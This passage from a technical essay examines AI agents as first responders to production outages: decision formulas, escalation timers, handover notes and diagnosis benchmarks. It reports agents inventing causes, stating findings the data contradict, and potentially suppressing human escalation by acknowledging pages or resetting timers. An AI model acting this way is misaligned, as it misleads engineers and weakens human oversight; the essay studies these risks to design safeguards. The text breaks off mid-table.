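Operators run systems in the vulnerable state on purpose because it is much more efficient. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a database that can handle 300 requests a second supports 3,000 because a cache answers 90% of them. Any fall in the hit rate at that load would overload the database. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) shows how engineers can build a performance model that predicts when a service becomes vulnerable. Few people could build one during an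 outage, but a team could do so beforehand and write the limits into the agent's runbook.

### When to act and when to keep diagnosing

A simple calculation can help an agent decide whether to act on its current diagnosis or investigate further. Let *p* be the chance that the diagnosis is right. If it is right, acting on it saves *B* minutes of outage. If it is wrong, acting costs *L* extra minutes. The average gain from acting now is

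pB − (1 − p)L

Suppose another *d* minutes of work would raise the chance of a correct diagnosis to *p′*. The average gain from investigating first and then acting is

p′B − (1 − p′)L − d

Subtracting the first expression from the second shows that the agent should diagnose first when

(p′ − p)(B + L) > d

For example, an agent might be 60% likely to be right and could reach 70% with four more minutes of work. A correct fix would save 30 minutes. If the action is easy to reverse and a mistake would add only two minutes, the higher accuracy would save an average of 0.1 × (30 + 2) = 3.2 minutes. That is less than the four minutes of extra work, so the agent should act. If a mistake would add 40 minutes, as it might when a restart empties a cache, the higher accuracy would save an average of 0.1 × (30 + 40) = 7 minutes, so the agent should keep diagnosing. With these numbers, the extra work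 is worthwhile when a mistake would add more than ten minutes.

Acting also has to be better than doing nothing, which requires *p* to exceed L / (B + L). That threshold is about 6% for the reversible action and 57% for the damaging one, which helps explain why the responders Hochstein describes will undo a recent change on weak evidence. The 6% figure assumes that the undo works. Mace writes that far too many teams think their services have safe rollbacks and learn otherwise during an outage, in which case *L* is much higher than two minutes.

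Whether the agent should act or diagnose first also depends on the severity of the incident. Suppose a mistaken restart would take the whole service down for four minutes. If everything is already down, the mistake wastes four minutes, the left side is 0.1 × 34 = 3.4, and the agent should act. If only 10% of requests are failing, four minutes of total outage does as much harm as 40 minutes of the partial failure, so *L* is 40 and the agent should diagnose. On this reasoning, Google's advice suits major outages, and a diagnostics-first procedure suits partial failures that a careless fix could make much worse.

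An agent that reads telemetry faster than a person has a smaller *d*. If the extra investigation takes it one minute instead of four, it should investigate first even when the action is reversible, since 3.2 is greater than 1.

The agent has to estimate all of these numbers, and *p* is especially hard. Hochstein calls current AI tools for incident response "hit-and-miss" and says their output gives little indication of how far to trust it. Overconfidence makes an agent more likely to act without gathering more evidence. If it puts its chance of being right at 95% when the real figure is 60%, it will calculate that more evidence could add at most five percentage points. Even for the damaging action, the expected gain would be at most 0.05 × 70 = 3.5, so the agent will go ahead.

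*p′* is the chance that the agent's best diagnosis after the extra work will be correct, and that diagnosis may differ from the current one. An agent that plans to restart the cache whatever it finds gains nothing by investigating.

Averages can also hide rare disasters. A 1% chance of causing an outage as long as IBM's, which lasted about 73.5 hours, adds 44 minutes to *L*. An agent that has never seen such an outage may leave that term out. Some losses can't be measured in minutes. Google says that if a bug may be corrupting data beyond recovery, freezing the system can be better than letting it run, even though the freeze lengthens the outage.

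An agent deciding whether to act before it has a diagnosis should consider future incidents as well as the present one. A restart that restores service tonight but erases the evidence may allow the same fault to return next week, so the agent should count the risk of a second outage against restarting, even if the restart would work. Often it can preserve the evidence by taking a few seconds to copy the logs before it acts. A reversible action can also serve as a test. If moving traffic to other servers doesn't reduce the errors, that result is evidence about the cause, and the agent can move the traffic back.

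In some incidents neither acting nor investigating is worthwhile. If the agent is only 50% likely to be right and a mistake adds 40 minutes to the outage, acting lengthens the outage by five minutes on average. If the agent has also run out of useful queries, more investigation only prolongs the outage, and it should pass the incident to someone who knows the system better.

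## How long an agent should search before calling a person

A language model can nearly always generate another query, so an agent may never conclude that it has run out of useful ones. An escalation timer calls a person when it expires, however promising the agent's current idea looks. Paging products used timers long before agents existed, and teams that deploy agents have added others. The timers differ in what starts and stops them.

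### What each timer measures

The most familiar timer covers an unanswered page. PagerDuty sells software that pages on-call engineers, and its *Escalation Policy Basics* gives an engineer 30 minutes by default to respond before the software contacts the next person on the list. Customers can shorten this to one minute, or to three if several people receive the page together. Datadog's *Escalation Policies* also sets a minimum of one minute and uses five in its example, while GitLab uses ten for a support operations team. The timer stops when an engineer acknowledges the page, which means telling the software that she is working on the incident, even if she then falls asleep again without fixing the fault.

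Some products therefore add a timer for incidents that someone has acknowledged but nobody has fixed. *Repeating acknowledged escalations*, a help page from the paging company incident.io, describes a timer that restarts the escalation from the top of the list if the alert is still active after a set interval, which can be from five minutes to four days. The repeats stop after seven days. *When to Page the Human*, a blog post about services that AI agents operate, rejects this kind of timer because a tired engineer may acknowledge each page to stop the noise without fixing the problem. It recommends a daily digest that separates acknowledged incidents from resolved ones. That may suit minor faults, but it is too slow for a failing payment service.

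For an incident without a known cause, the best-known limit is an hour. Google's *Managing Incidents* describes a team that declares a formal incident, with a commander and assigned roles, if any of these is true: the problem needs a second team, customers can see the outage, or the problem remains unsolved after "an hour's concentrated analysis". The hour therefore matters only for problems that customers can't see and one team can handle. The limit is also meant for people. An agent may run the same queries in a few minutes, so its limit should probably be much shorter.

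Another timer sets how long the agent waits after a mitigation before checking whether the service has recovered. Google's AI Operator waits for a preset period, and if the incident is still going on, it investigates again and plans a different mitigation. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't give the length of the wait or a maximum number of attempts. Without a maximum, an agent could try one wrong fix after another and never call anyone. The right wait depends on the fault. Restarting the shop's payment servers would have passed a five-minute check, even though it would have helped for only about an hour.

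A budget limits the queries, tokens or money an agent can use. Zhao and colleagues require one even for read-only agents. DevHelm, a small monitoring company, publishes its limits in *AI SRE*. Its agent gets at most 25 turns per investigation and pauses after every five to report to the on-call engineer, who can redirect it. Most investigations take 10 to 15 turns, and a typical one costs about $6. Once the day's spending passes $10, new investigations wait for human approval. The investigation of a day's third serious incident would therefore typically have to wait, so the limit takes effect on the worst days. DevHelm can tolerate this because it notifies the engineer whether or not the agent investigates.

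An agent needs a time limit as well as a turn limit, and it should hand over to a person when it reaches either one. DevHelm's investigations usually last three to eight minutes, but 25 turns could take an hour if a fault also slows down the log database.

### Teams that put an agent first

Google's AI Alert system intercepts an alert before a person receives it. Its agents then have about two minutes to query monitoring data, logs and recent changes in parallel and attach what they find to the alert, but they can't change anything. AI Operator, which Google describes as the first responder to production alerts, escalates as soon as it determines that it can't identify the root cause or that the incident falls outside its safe limits. This rule doesn't restrict how long the agent can look for the cause, so the search still needs a time limit.

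PagerDuty effectively sets the timer to zero. According to its *Trigger Paige via Escalation Policy*, the company's agent, Paige, starts work when the incident does, alongside the engineer on call, and never delays the engineer's page. Customers could sign up for the feature from 31 July, according to PagerDuty's *SRE Agent on Escalation Policies now available for Early Access* (2026), and can limit the agent to incidents of a certain priority or severity, according to Russo's *SRE Agent Enhancements* (2026). Because the agent works in parallel, it can't prolong an outage by holding back a page, but it also can't spare the engineer from being woken at night.

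Connecting Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent to PagerDuty could stop escalation before a person has responded. According to Microsoft, the agent checks PagerDuty for new incidents every minute and can acknowledge them itself. PagerDuty stops escalating once a responder acknowledges an incident. If the on-call engineer sleeps through her first notification and the agent acknowledges the incident a minute later, PagerDuty won't call her colleague, assuming it treats the agent's acknowledgement like any other. A team can prevent this by letting only people acknowledge pages, or by adding a second timer that the agent can't stop.

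Anthropic uses its model Claude as first responder for the system that tests and deploys the company's code. According to Anthropic's *Claude on call*, the median time from the opening of an incident to Claude's first analysis is 14 minutes, and the quickest analyses identify the root cause in four minutes or less. Anthropic sells the product it describes, and it doesn't report how often these analyses were correct. Claude also decides whether an alert can wait until morning. In a sample rule, it pages the engineer if more than 2% of requests fail for over five minutes, unless a known deployment is under way. The five-minute threshold filters out brief spikes and doesn't limit how long Claude investigates. The deployment exception is risky because a faulty release could go unreported until the deployment window closes.

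If a team had Anthropic's median time to a first analysis and waited for that analysis before paging anyone, the page would be delayed by at least 14 minutes in half of all incidents. Whether that delay is acceptable depends on how much the outage costs.

### Working out the time limit

Suppose an outage costs *c* dollars a minute, a page costs *K* dollars in working time and lost sleep, and a person ends the outage *D* minutes after being paged. Let *T* be the number of minutes the agent needs to find a verified cause, and assume for simplicity that finding it ends the outage. Let *S(t)* be the chance that the agent is still searching after *t* minutes, and let *f(t)* be the probability density of *T*, which is roughly the chance that the agent finds the cause in the minute after *t*.

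Now set the timer to *t*. The agent keeps working after the page, so the outage ends at *T* or at *t* + *D*, whichever comes first. The software pages someone only if the agent is still searching at *t*. The expected cost is

c · E[min(T, t + D)] + K · S(t)

The average outage, E[min(T, t + D)], equals the area under *S* from zero to *t* + *D*. Making the timer a minute longer therefore adds about *S(t + D)* minutes to the average outage. It also lowers the chance of a page by about *f(t)*. At the best timer the saving equals the cost:

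K · f(t) = c · S(t + D)

If waiting costs more than it saves from the start and continues to do so, the best timer is zero.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the formula. The agent solves 60% of incidents, in five minutes on average with an exponential distribution, and never solves the rest. This gives

S(t) = 0.4 + 0.6e^(−t/5) and f(t) = 0.12e^(−t/5)

Let *K* be $500 and *D* be 30 minutes. Half an hour after the page, the agent has solved almost everything it ever will, so *S(t + D)* is very close to 0.4. The condition then simplifies to

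t ≈ 5 ln(150/c)

| Cost of outage per minute | Best timer | Expected cost with best timer | Expected cost if the page goes out at once | Expected cost with a 30-minute timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 13.5 minutes | $424 | $650 | $471 |
| $100 | 2 minutes | $1,981 | $1,999 | $2,901 |
| $1,000 | Zero | $15,493 | $15,493 | $27,201 |

Letting the agent search first saves a substantial share of the cost only when each minute of outage costs little. At $100 a minute, the best timer saves $18 compared with paging someone immediately, but a 30-minute timer costs $920 more than the best one. Above about $150 a minute, the page should go out immediately. A team that doesn't know what its outages cost loses less by setting the timer too short than by setting it too long.

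The timer is useful because the agent can't solve some incidents, and the longer it searches without finding a cause, the more likely it is that the current incident is one of them. In the example, that probability rises from 40% at the start to 91% after 13.5 minutes. If the agent could solve every incident, at a constant rate, a long search would be no reason to expect failure, and the best policy would be to page a person immediately or never.

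The formula also gives a shorter timer when responders are fast. If a person could end the outage in five minutes instead of 30, the best timer at $100 a minute would fall from two minutes to zero, because each minute of waiting would more often delay a fix that only the person could make. *D* includes the time before anyone starts work. For critical cases that customers escalate to its support engineers, AWS aims to respond within 5 minutes on its top plan and 15 on the next plan down, and the repair comes after that.

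A team can estimate *S* and *f* by running its agent in shadow mode and recording when, if ever, it names the cause that the postmortem later confirms. Vendors' figures are a poor substitute. Microsoft, for example, says its agent finds the root cause in two to five minutes but doesn't say what share of incidents the agent never solves, and the best timer is very sensitive to that share.

### Where timers fail

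A timer pages a person if the agent finds nothing, but it doesn't help when the agent confidently names the wrong cause, because that stops the timer. DevHelm estimates that in about 5% of sessions its agent states something the data contradict, such as that the database connection pool is exhausted when only 30% of the connections are in use. The formula would count such an error as a solved incident and the avoided page as a benefit.

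DevHelm makes its agent cite a metric value or log line for each claim and marks claims without one as unverified. This catches invented findings, but an agent can cite real data and still draw the wrong conclusion. It is safer to stop the escalation timer only when the service has recovered, because a wrong diagnosis then leaves the timer running. Approval by an engineer is a weaker safeguard, since people often check an agent's work poorly.

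A confidence threshold can trigger escalation before the timer runs out. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive one for an agent that must either act on its answer or ask a person. If asking costs *c*ₗ and a wrong action costs *c*ᵥᵥ, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being right is below

1 − cₗ/cᵥᵥ

If a mistake is four times as bad as asking a person, an agent should act only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. This rule assumes that the agent can estimate that probability accurately. In tests on recorded human decisions, such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations, eight models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. The models also differed in how readily they asked for help. GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to ask when told that a prediction was about 53% accurate, but GPT-5-nano reached that point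 only at 91%. Switching between models in the same family could therefore change how often an agent pages people, even with identical instructions.

Telling GPT-5-mini the cost of a mistake and giving it more room to reason raised its share of correct decisions from 64.7% to 87.1%. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, made almost no errors after being trained to calculate the expected cost step by step, but its accuracy fell to about 84% when it was no longer told how reliable the prediction was. Nobody can give an agent that reliability figure during a new incident. The tasks were also single yes-or-no decisions with no investigation or time limit. No controlled test of escalation timers for AI agents appears to have been published, so teams have to choose their limits by calculation and experience.

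Resets can also keep a timer from expiring. incident.io lets customers postpone a repeat page whenever someone posts an update or changes the incident's summary, to avoid interrupting people who are making progress. If an agent posts an update every two minutes, a five-minute timer that works this way never expires. The same happens if the timer restarts with each new hypothesis, since a language model can produce hypotheses indefinitely. The timer should start at the alert and run in software outside the agent, and only a person should be able to extend it. The agent may still call a person early if no available query would distinguish between the remaining explanations.

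A deadline might also lead an agent to report whichever explanation looks most likely when time runs out. One precaution is to have a separate agent decide when to stop. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* describes a research system, Flow-of-Action, that does this, so the agents that gather the evidence don't also decide when it is sufficient. Teams should also accept "no verified cause" as a valid result and require as much evidence for a fix near the deadline as at the start.

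### Too many pages

Shorter timers produce more pages. In the example, 44% of incidents lead to a page with the 13.5-minute timer, 80% with the two-minute timer and all of them with a zero-minute timer. A team with five incidents per shift would get about two, four and five pages respectively. Ilmo's *My notes on the SRE book* gives Google's limit as an average of two events per 8- to 12-hour shift. Google's *On-Call* quotes a reader whose on-call engineer receives about a hundred pages in 24 hours and ignores many of them.

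*K* should therefore include the risk that an engineer ignores the next page because she has already had too many. If this doubles *K* to $1,000, the best timer at $100 a minute rises from 2 to about 5.5 minutes. But a longer timer delays urgent pages, so a team should first reduce unnecessary pages by merging duplicate alerts and leaving minor faults until morning.

### What the next person needs

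The agent first has to call the right person. Atlassian's *What is an escalation policy?* distinguishes escalation by seniority from escalation by expertise. An agent that can't explain a database fault needs a database engineer, and the on-call engineer's manager may know less about databases than the on-call engineer does.

Google's *Incident Response* advises responders to keep a record of their debugging and mitigation as they work. This matters even more for an agent with a limited number of turns, because it may run out before it can write a summary at the end. When AI Operator escalates, it posts its full investigation history to Google's incident platform. The history is useful for checking details, but an engineer who has just woken up needs a short summary first. Google recommends putting the most important information at the top of an incident document, and *When to Page the Human*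 uses the same six fields in every message.

The handover must include failed fixes and any changes still in progress. Google's *Managing Incidents* describes a fictional engineer, Mary, who rolls back a release without success. A colleague then changes the live servers without telling her, and the servers restart and crash. An agent could cause the same problem for an engineer who has just taken over. The timer formula assumes that the agent keeps working after paging someone. This is safe only if the agent stops making changes and sends its new findings to the person in charge.

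For the payment incident, a handover after ten minutes might look like this, with some invented details:

```
IMPACT     Payments slow since about 14:50; 4% take over a second.
           Checkout is logging thousands of failures.
CHANGES    New payment release at 14:00. The agent changed nothing.
KNOWN      Traces place the delay inside the payment service.
RULED OUT  Rush of customers (orders are flat).
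           Slow database (its own timings are normal).
OPEN       The release, or a fault in the servers themselves.
UNCHECKED  Memory use on each server. The agent has no access.
NEXT       Compare memory on old and new versions, then decide
           whether to roll back.
CONTROL    Please confirm that you are taking over. The agent will
           make no changes.
```

The last field follows Google's rule that human commanders state explicitly that they are handing over and stay on the call until the successor firmly accepts. An agent can't assume that anyone has read a message it sent. The timer for unanswered pages should keep running until a person confirms, and if it runs out, the same message should go to the next person on the list.

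## Experiments on diagnosis: how often agents find the true cause

The best escalation timer depends on how many incidents an agent can solve, and whether it should act early depends on how often its diagnosis is right. Researchers estimate these rates by giving agents stored telemetry from failures whose causes are known. The agents can query the records but can't change anything, so the tests measure only diagnosis. Scores for 2026 models range from about 20% to 90%, largely because the tests differ in what they count as a correct answer.

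### OpenRCA and OpenRCA 2.0

Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) collects 335 failures from three enterprise systems, with more than 68 GB of metrics, logs and traces. In each case, an agent must identify one or more of three things: the faulty component, the reason it failed and the time the fault began. It solves the case only if every requested item is right. The time must be correct to within 60 seconds (Gopal and Krishnan, *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, 2026). In January 2025 the best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write and run its own analysis code, solved 38 of the 335 cases (11.34%).

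Scores have roughly tripled since then. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA*, a leaderboard page, lists 34.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, though this figure was reported by the model's developer. Gopal and Krishnan cite results for RCAFlow, a 2026 system that turns troubleshooting documents into workflows. Using the model DeepSeek-V3, it solved 40.44% of the cases from a bank, 34.46% from an online market and 47.06% from a telecom company. Without its file of rules for interpreting these systems' data, it solved only 12.50%, 10.14% and 15.69%. Most of its success therefore came from knowledge about these three systems, and a company that has not written such rules should expect much lower scores.

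OpenRCA is easier than a live incident in one respect, because every agent is given the correct 30-minute window to search. But its scoring may be unfair. *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis*, by Traversal, a vendor in this market, argues that in some cases the evidence does not single out the labelled cause. An agent that correctly reported that the evidence was inconclusive would score zero.

A correct component name can also be a lucky guess. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRCA 2.0*, therefore recorded the path each fault took through the system as well as its origin. Their 500 cases use injected faults, which engineers cause on purpose. The researchers knew where each fault began, so they could follow its effects forward and verify every step. On average, across 11 frontier models in June 2026, agents

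- named at least one faulty service in 76.0% of cases
- connected that service to the visible symptom by a verified causal path in 61.5%
- named exactly the right set of causes in 20.7%.

About one in five correct names therefore came without a verified explanation. The name may be enough to decide whom to wake, since it shows that the shop's incident should go to the payment team and not the checkout team. But an engineer who has to change the live system can't tell from the name alone whether to roll back the release, restart the servers or add memory. Without the explanation, she also can't predict which symptoms should clear if the fix works.

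The 20.7% matters because an agent fails that test if it misses a cause or adds a false one, and either mistake can lead to a bad fix. If checkout's retries are also keeping the payment service overloaded, rolling back the release won't end the outage. If the agent wrongly lists the database as a cause, someone may restart a healthy database.

Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, found a similar gap in 5,000 recorded investigations. They asked each agent to draw the links along which the fault had spread. If E is the agent's set of links and E* the true set, the score is

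2|E ∩ E*| / (|E| + |E*|)

If there are three true links and an agent draws three, two of them correct, it scores 0.67. No configuration averaged above 0.67, even on the cases where it named the right service. Replacing Qwen3.5-plus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one agent raised how often it named the right service from 79.2% to 90.0%, but its link score on those correct cases rose only from 0.66 to 0.67.

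### What injected faults and single answers leave out

Some of the highest recent scores are on RCAtlas. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) built this set of 90 cases from eight public datasets. In October 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, ranked the right component first in 87.0% of the cases. Agents on RCAtlas don't have to give the reason for the failure or the time it happened, which partly explains why this score is so far above the OpenRCA scores.

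The researchers also screened 542 published cases to remove those that would have made the comparison unfair, and chose the 90 from the 348 that remained. They rejected 56 because neither a model nor an automatic check could find any evidence of the fault, and 69 because the period before the fault was not clean. They also rejected cases with several faults. On-call engineers can't screen their incidents this way, so 87% is an estimate for incidents that leave clear evidence of a single fault.

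Injected faults can also be easy to diagnose because the faulty service shows the most prominent symptom. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) found this in most cases in the popular datasets it studied, so simple correlation could find the faulty service. That method would fail on the shop's payment incident, because checkout's symptoms were more alarming than the payment service's. Injection also covers only the faults that someone thought to inject.

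Scoring only the final answer rewards guessing, so for one of its datasets, *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) also scores whether the agent cited the key evidence. Many studies score free-text answers by how closely their wording resembles the reference answer, but *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) points out that this can hide a partly wrong diagnosis. For example, "the cache filled up" and "the cache emptied" have similar wording but call for different fixes.

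An agent can also name several components in the hope that one is right. ITBench-AA, a benchmark with scores for 2026 models, deducts marks for this. Hugging Face reports that Claude Opus 4.7 has the highest score, 47%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 30% and averaged 83 turns per case, while the much cheaper Gemma 4 31B scored 37% and averaged 58 turns. Some models that investigated at length lost marks because they named symptoms or upstream mechanisms as well as the correct cause.

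In *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) audited benchmarks covering 11 subsystems. They warn against choosing a method for one subsystem by its overall score, which may mislead a buyer even if it is fair.

### Whether a fixed procedure helps

Flow-of-Action (Pei et al., 2025) is the most direct test of written procedures. The system matches an incident to a standard operating procedure and follows its steps. One agent proposes actions, another writes code, and a judge decides after each procedure whether the system has found the root cause. Flow-of-Action located 64.01% of faults correctly, compared with 35.50% for an unconstrained agent that chose each step after seeing the last result.

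The difference of 28.5 percentage points is large, but the procedures may not account for all of it, since Flow-of-Action also had the additional agents. According to Bi and colleagues, it had a further advantage because the alert in the original design states the type of fault, such as "Network Issue", which the system uses to choose a procedure. On-call engineers often have to work out the type of fault themselves.

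Bi and colleagues retested Flow-of-Action on RCAtlas without that hint. They used three mid-priced models from 2026: GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. The table gives average scores, although Codex ran on only the first two models.

| Method | Model calls fixed in advance | Correct first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, a general coding agent | None | 77.2% |
| Agent that writes its own database queries | None | 72.8% |
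| A single call to the model, without tools | None, but rules select the evidence | 65.3% |
| Flow-of-Action | 51% | 53.3% |
| RCA-Agent, the original OpenRCA agent | 29% | 43.3% |
| NSigma, a statistical method | Uses no language model | 38.9% |
| Random choice | Uses no language model | 5.5% |

One case shows how following a procedure can lead to the wrong cause. In Kubernetes, an object called a Service passes requests on to the pods that run a program. The Service for an inventory program matched no pods, so the shopping cart's requests to inventory were refused. The cart's error rate rose sharply, while inventory raised no errors because it had stopped receiving requests. The decisive evidence was in the cart's logs, where lines reporting refused connections to inventory increased from 43 to 609. Flow-of-Action matched the incident to a general procedure that doesn't include reading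 logs, and its judge accepted the cart as the cause after the first round. Codex and the query-writing agent read the logs and correctly identified inventory.

This retest is also inconclusive. Flow-of-Action has no public code, so Bi and colleagues rebuilt it from the paper and wrote its 12 procedures, only four of which read logs. Better procedures might have scored higher. On the 17 cases with all four kinds of data (metrics, logs, traces and Kubernetes events), Flow-of-Action and Codex both scored 70.6%. Fixing more of the calls also didn't consistently lower accuracy, as RCA-Agent's results show. Bi and colleagues add that procedures may still help weaker models, which many of the procedures were designed for.

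Lu and colleagues nevertheless found the same ordering on a different benchmark, with general-purpose agents ahead of those built for root-cause analysis. Using Qwen3.5-plus, the three best general-purpose agents named the right service in 77.6% to 79.6% of 500 cases, compared with 42.6% to 53.4% for five specialised agents. The two groups differed in more than their procedures, because the specialised agents kept their own methods of reading the data.

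Gopal and Krishnan kept the evidence the same. They extracted the anomalies from OpenRCA's market data in advance and gave them to GPT-5.2 with or without a five-step procedure: list the anomalies, group them, analyse each group, select a cause and reconsider the choice. They also varied whether the model received rules about which readings indicate which fault. A separate pipeline had derived the rules from labelled failures on a sister deployment of the same system. These are the numbers of cases solved out of 78:

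| Instruction | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Five-step procedure | 11 (14.1%) | 28 (35.9%) |
| Simple request for a diagnosis | 22 (28.2%) | 33 (42.3%) |

The model did better without the procedure in both columns, but after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, the difference could be due to chance. The gain from adding the rules to the procedure remained statistically significant after that correction. Much of the procedure's apparent harm may come from an instruction to favour the anomaly that started earliest. Removing only that instruction produced a net gain of eight cases.

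DiagGuard, a looser procedure built by Lu and colleagues, has more encouraging results. It leaves the agent free to choose its queries, but first gives it a list of checks against common mistakes and a summary of the available data. It also makes the agent reconcile its answer with the evidence it has collected before committing to that answer. Accuracy rose in all 14 combinations of agent, model and benchmark, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. The smallest gain was two cases out of 57, and the largest was for an agent that had been right only 3.5% of the time. The most reliable result comes from five repeated runs on 400 incidents, in which accuracy rose from 43.5% to 52.5% and the cost per incident rose from $0.09 to $0.16.

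Procedures seem to help when they make an agent look at evidence it would otherwise skip, and to do harm when they restrict what it can read or dictate which anomaly it blames. The memory-alert file described earlier is closer to DiagGuard, since it requires a list of changes and at least three possible causes but leaves the choice of queries to the agent. Nobody has tested that file, and none of these experiments tests the main benefit of a diagnostics-first procedure, which is that an agent can't destroy evidence or make an outage worse if it can't change anything.

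### Invented causes and misread evidence

Two researchers on Lu and colleagues' team examined 154 failed investigations by one agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 50 of them and Qwen3.5-plus in 104. In 82% of the Sonnet failures and 20% of the Qwen failures, the agent reported a made-up faulty state that was not among those the task allowed. These failures made up about 8% of the 500 cases Sonnet attempted and about 4% of the 500 Qwen attempted. The true shares of all cases may be higher, because the researchers examined only wrong answers.

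Sonnet was right more often than Qwen, but it invented a state in a much larger share of its failures. Being right more often therefore doesn't make an agent's wrong answers easier to recognise.

The agents also often misread real data. In 86% of Sonnet's failures and 62% of Qwen's, the agent misunderstood what a record meant, for example by confusing the service that made a call with the one that received it. The agent trusted the most prominent signal in 42% of Sonnet's failures and 33% of Qwen's, and took the absence of a signal as evidence of health in 30% and 44%. This last mistake would rule out the inventory service as the cause. Qwen more often failed to collect evidence. In 52% of its failures, it never compared the incident with a healthy period, versus 26% of Sonnet's.

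DevHelm's citation rule can't catch these misreadings. DiagGuard reduced several kinds of omission, but the share of runs that misunderstood a record rose from 11.8% to 13.6%, a change that could be due to chance.

### Incident reports and compromised hosts

*CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether language models can predict the cause and mitigation of an incident from written reports. The reports describe real production failures at Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, Atlassian and GitHub. Companies write them after the event, and their summaries often reveal the answer, so the researchers kept only what was known when the incident was first reported and deleted sentences that gave away the cause or the fix.

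Two people labelled each report independently. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.89 to 0.91 for the Azure and Google reports but only 0.63 to 0.64 for the GitHub and Atlassian reports. They settled their differences by discussion, but some model answers marked wrong on the GitHub and Atlassian reports may still be defensible. The benchmark also excludes reports that give no cause or no mitigation, and these may include some of the hardest incidents. The reports are public, so a model may have seen them in training.

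In security incidents, the attacker also hides the evidence. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) tested 23 models on ten computers that the researchers had broken into. Each model received read-only copies of the disks, along with alerts and scan results from a security product. It had to reconstruct each attack and write a plan to repair the damage. Three other models marked the work against 280 checkpoints. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 72.4% averaged over finding problems and planning repairs. No model found and dealt with every problem on any of the ten computers.

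The models reliably found what the alerts pointed to but often missed intrusions that had set off no alert. On average, they passed 75.4% of the checks for identifying the intrusion and 58.8% of those for persistence mechanisms, the hidden arrangements that let an attacker return. Their repair plans were weaker than their diagnoses, since they tended to propose the obvious first fix and leave out the rest. On one computer, the attacker had installed cryptocurrency-mining software and set up scheduled tasks and system services to restart it. A responder who only stopped the mining program would clear the alert, but the program would soon start again.

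### Confidence and abstention

An escalation rule should be based on when an agent is likely to be wrong. Most of these benchmarks offer little help with this because they reward guessing. RCAtlas gives zero for both missing and wrong answers, so an agent that is only 10% sure gains by answering. In production, a wrong answer can do far more harm than a request for help. If it is four times as bad, as in the earlier example, an agent that always answers must be right 75% of the time to match one that always calls a person. GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex would meet that threshold on RCAtlas, but Flow-of-Action would not.

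Neither Bi and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues report whether an agent's stated confidence predicts that its diagnosis is correct. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured overconfidence in loan approvals and similar decisions, and it may be smaller or larger in incident response. Until a team has checked its own agent's stated confidence against confirmed causes, it has little reason to use that confidence to trigger escalation.

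Repeating the investigation might give a better signal of when to escalate. Bi and colleagues ran Codex and the query-writing agent three times on each case. With GPT-6 Luna, the weaker model, about a third of cases changed between right and wrong across runs, and Codex's accuracy varied from 62% to 76%. With GPT-6.1 Sol, only 7% to 8% of cases changed. A team could escalate whenever two runs disagree, which would flag many doubtful answers from GPT-6 Luna. But GPT-6.1 Sol failed in all three runs on roughly a tenth of cases. If it gave the same wrong answer each time, comparing runs would miss the error, and the study doesn't report how often that happened.

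The length of an agent's search is another clue to whether its diagnosis is right. In Lu and colleagues' tests, Claude Code running on Qwen3.5-plus averaged 51 rounds of queries when it was right and 63 when it was wrong, and the other agents that worked step by step showed the same tendency. This supports limiting the number of turns, although hard cases may just take longer.

Extra reasoning also added little accuracy in the tests by Bi and colleagues. GPT-6.1 Sol with the query-writing agent was right in 85.6% of cases and took 45 seconds. The most accurate setup, the same model in Codex with more reasoning, was right in 88.9% and took 277 seconds. By the earlier formula, waiting almost four more minutes for 3.3 percentage points is worthwhile only if the time a correct fix saves and the time a mistake adds total at least about 117 minutes. In the earlier example of the damaging restart,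 the total was 70 minutes. The gain also amounts to three cases out of 90, so it may be due to chance.

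## Experiments in which agents change a running system

Researchers break a test system on purpose and let an agent repair it while it runs, so they can measure what happens when the agent acts on its diagnosis.

### How a live test works

Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, present a testbed with 90 problems. A typical run has six steps:

1. The testbed deploys an application on Kubernetes, such as a small social network made up of many services.
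2. A program sends the application requests, as customers would.
3. Another program injects a fault, such as a wrong port number in the settings of the service that handles users.
4. The agent reads metrics, logs and traces and submits a written diagnosis.
5. The agent changes the system with the commands an engineer would use, and reports when it has finished.
6. The testbed checks whether the fault is gone, whether requests succeed and whether the system's processes are healthy.

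A language model grades the diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions about it. Its verdict matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. Ordinary software checks the repair, so an agent can't pass that step by writing a persuasive report. Some runs also include noise: brief, minor disturbances that the agent has to tell apart from the real fault. The largest trial system has only about 40 services, while some large companies run thousands.

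### First scores and newer ones

AIOpsLab and ITBench are two earlier testbeds, both from 2025. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives early scores on them for agents running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. AIOpsLab's own agent repaired 46.2% of 13 problems, and ITBench's own agent repaired 9.2% of 18. The paper's agent, also called STRATUS, repaired nine problems on each testbed, or 69.2% and 50.0%.

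Clark and colleagues later moved 34 problems from these two testbeds into SREGym and tested models from early 2026 on them. They also wrote 13 problems of types missing from the older testbeds, including disk errors and metastable failures. The table gives results without noise.

| Agent and model | Older problems repaired | Older problems diagnosed and repaired | New kinds repaired | New kinds diagnosed and repaired |
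|---|---|---|---|---|
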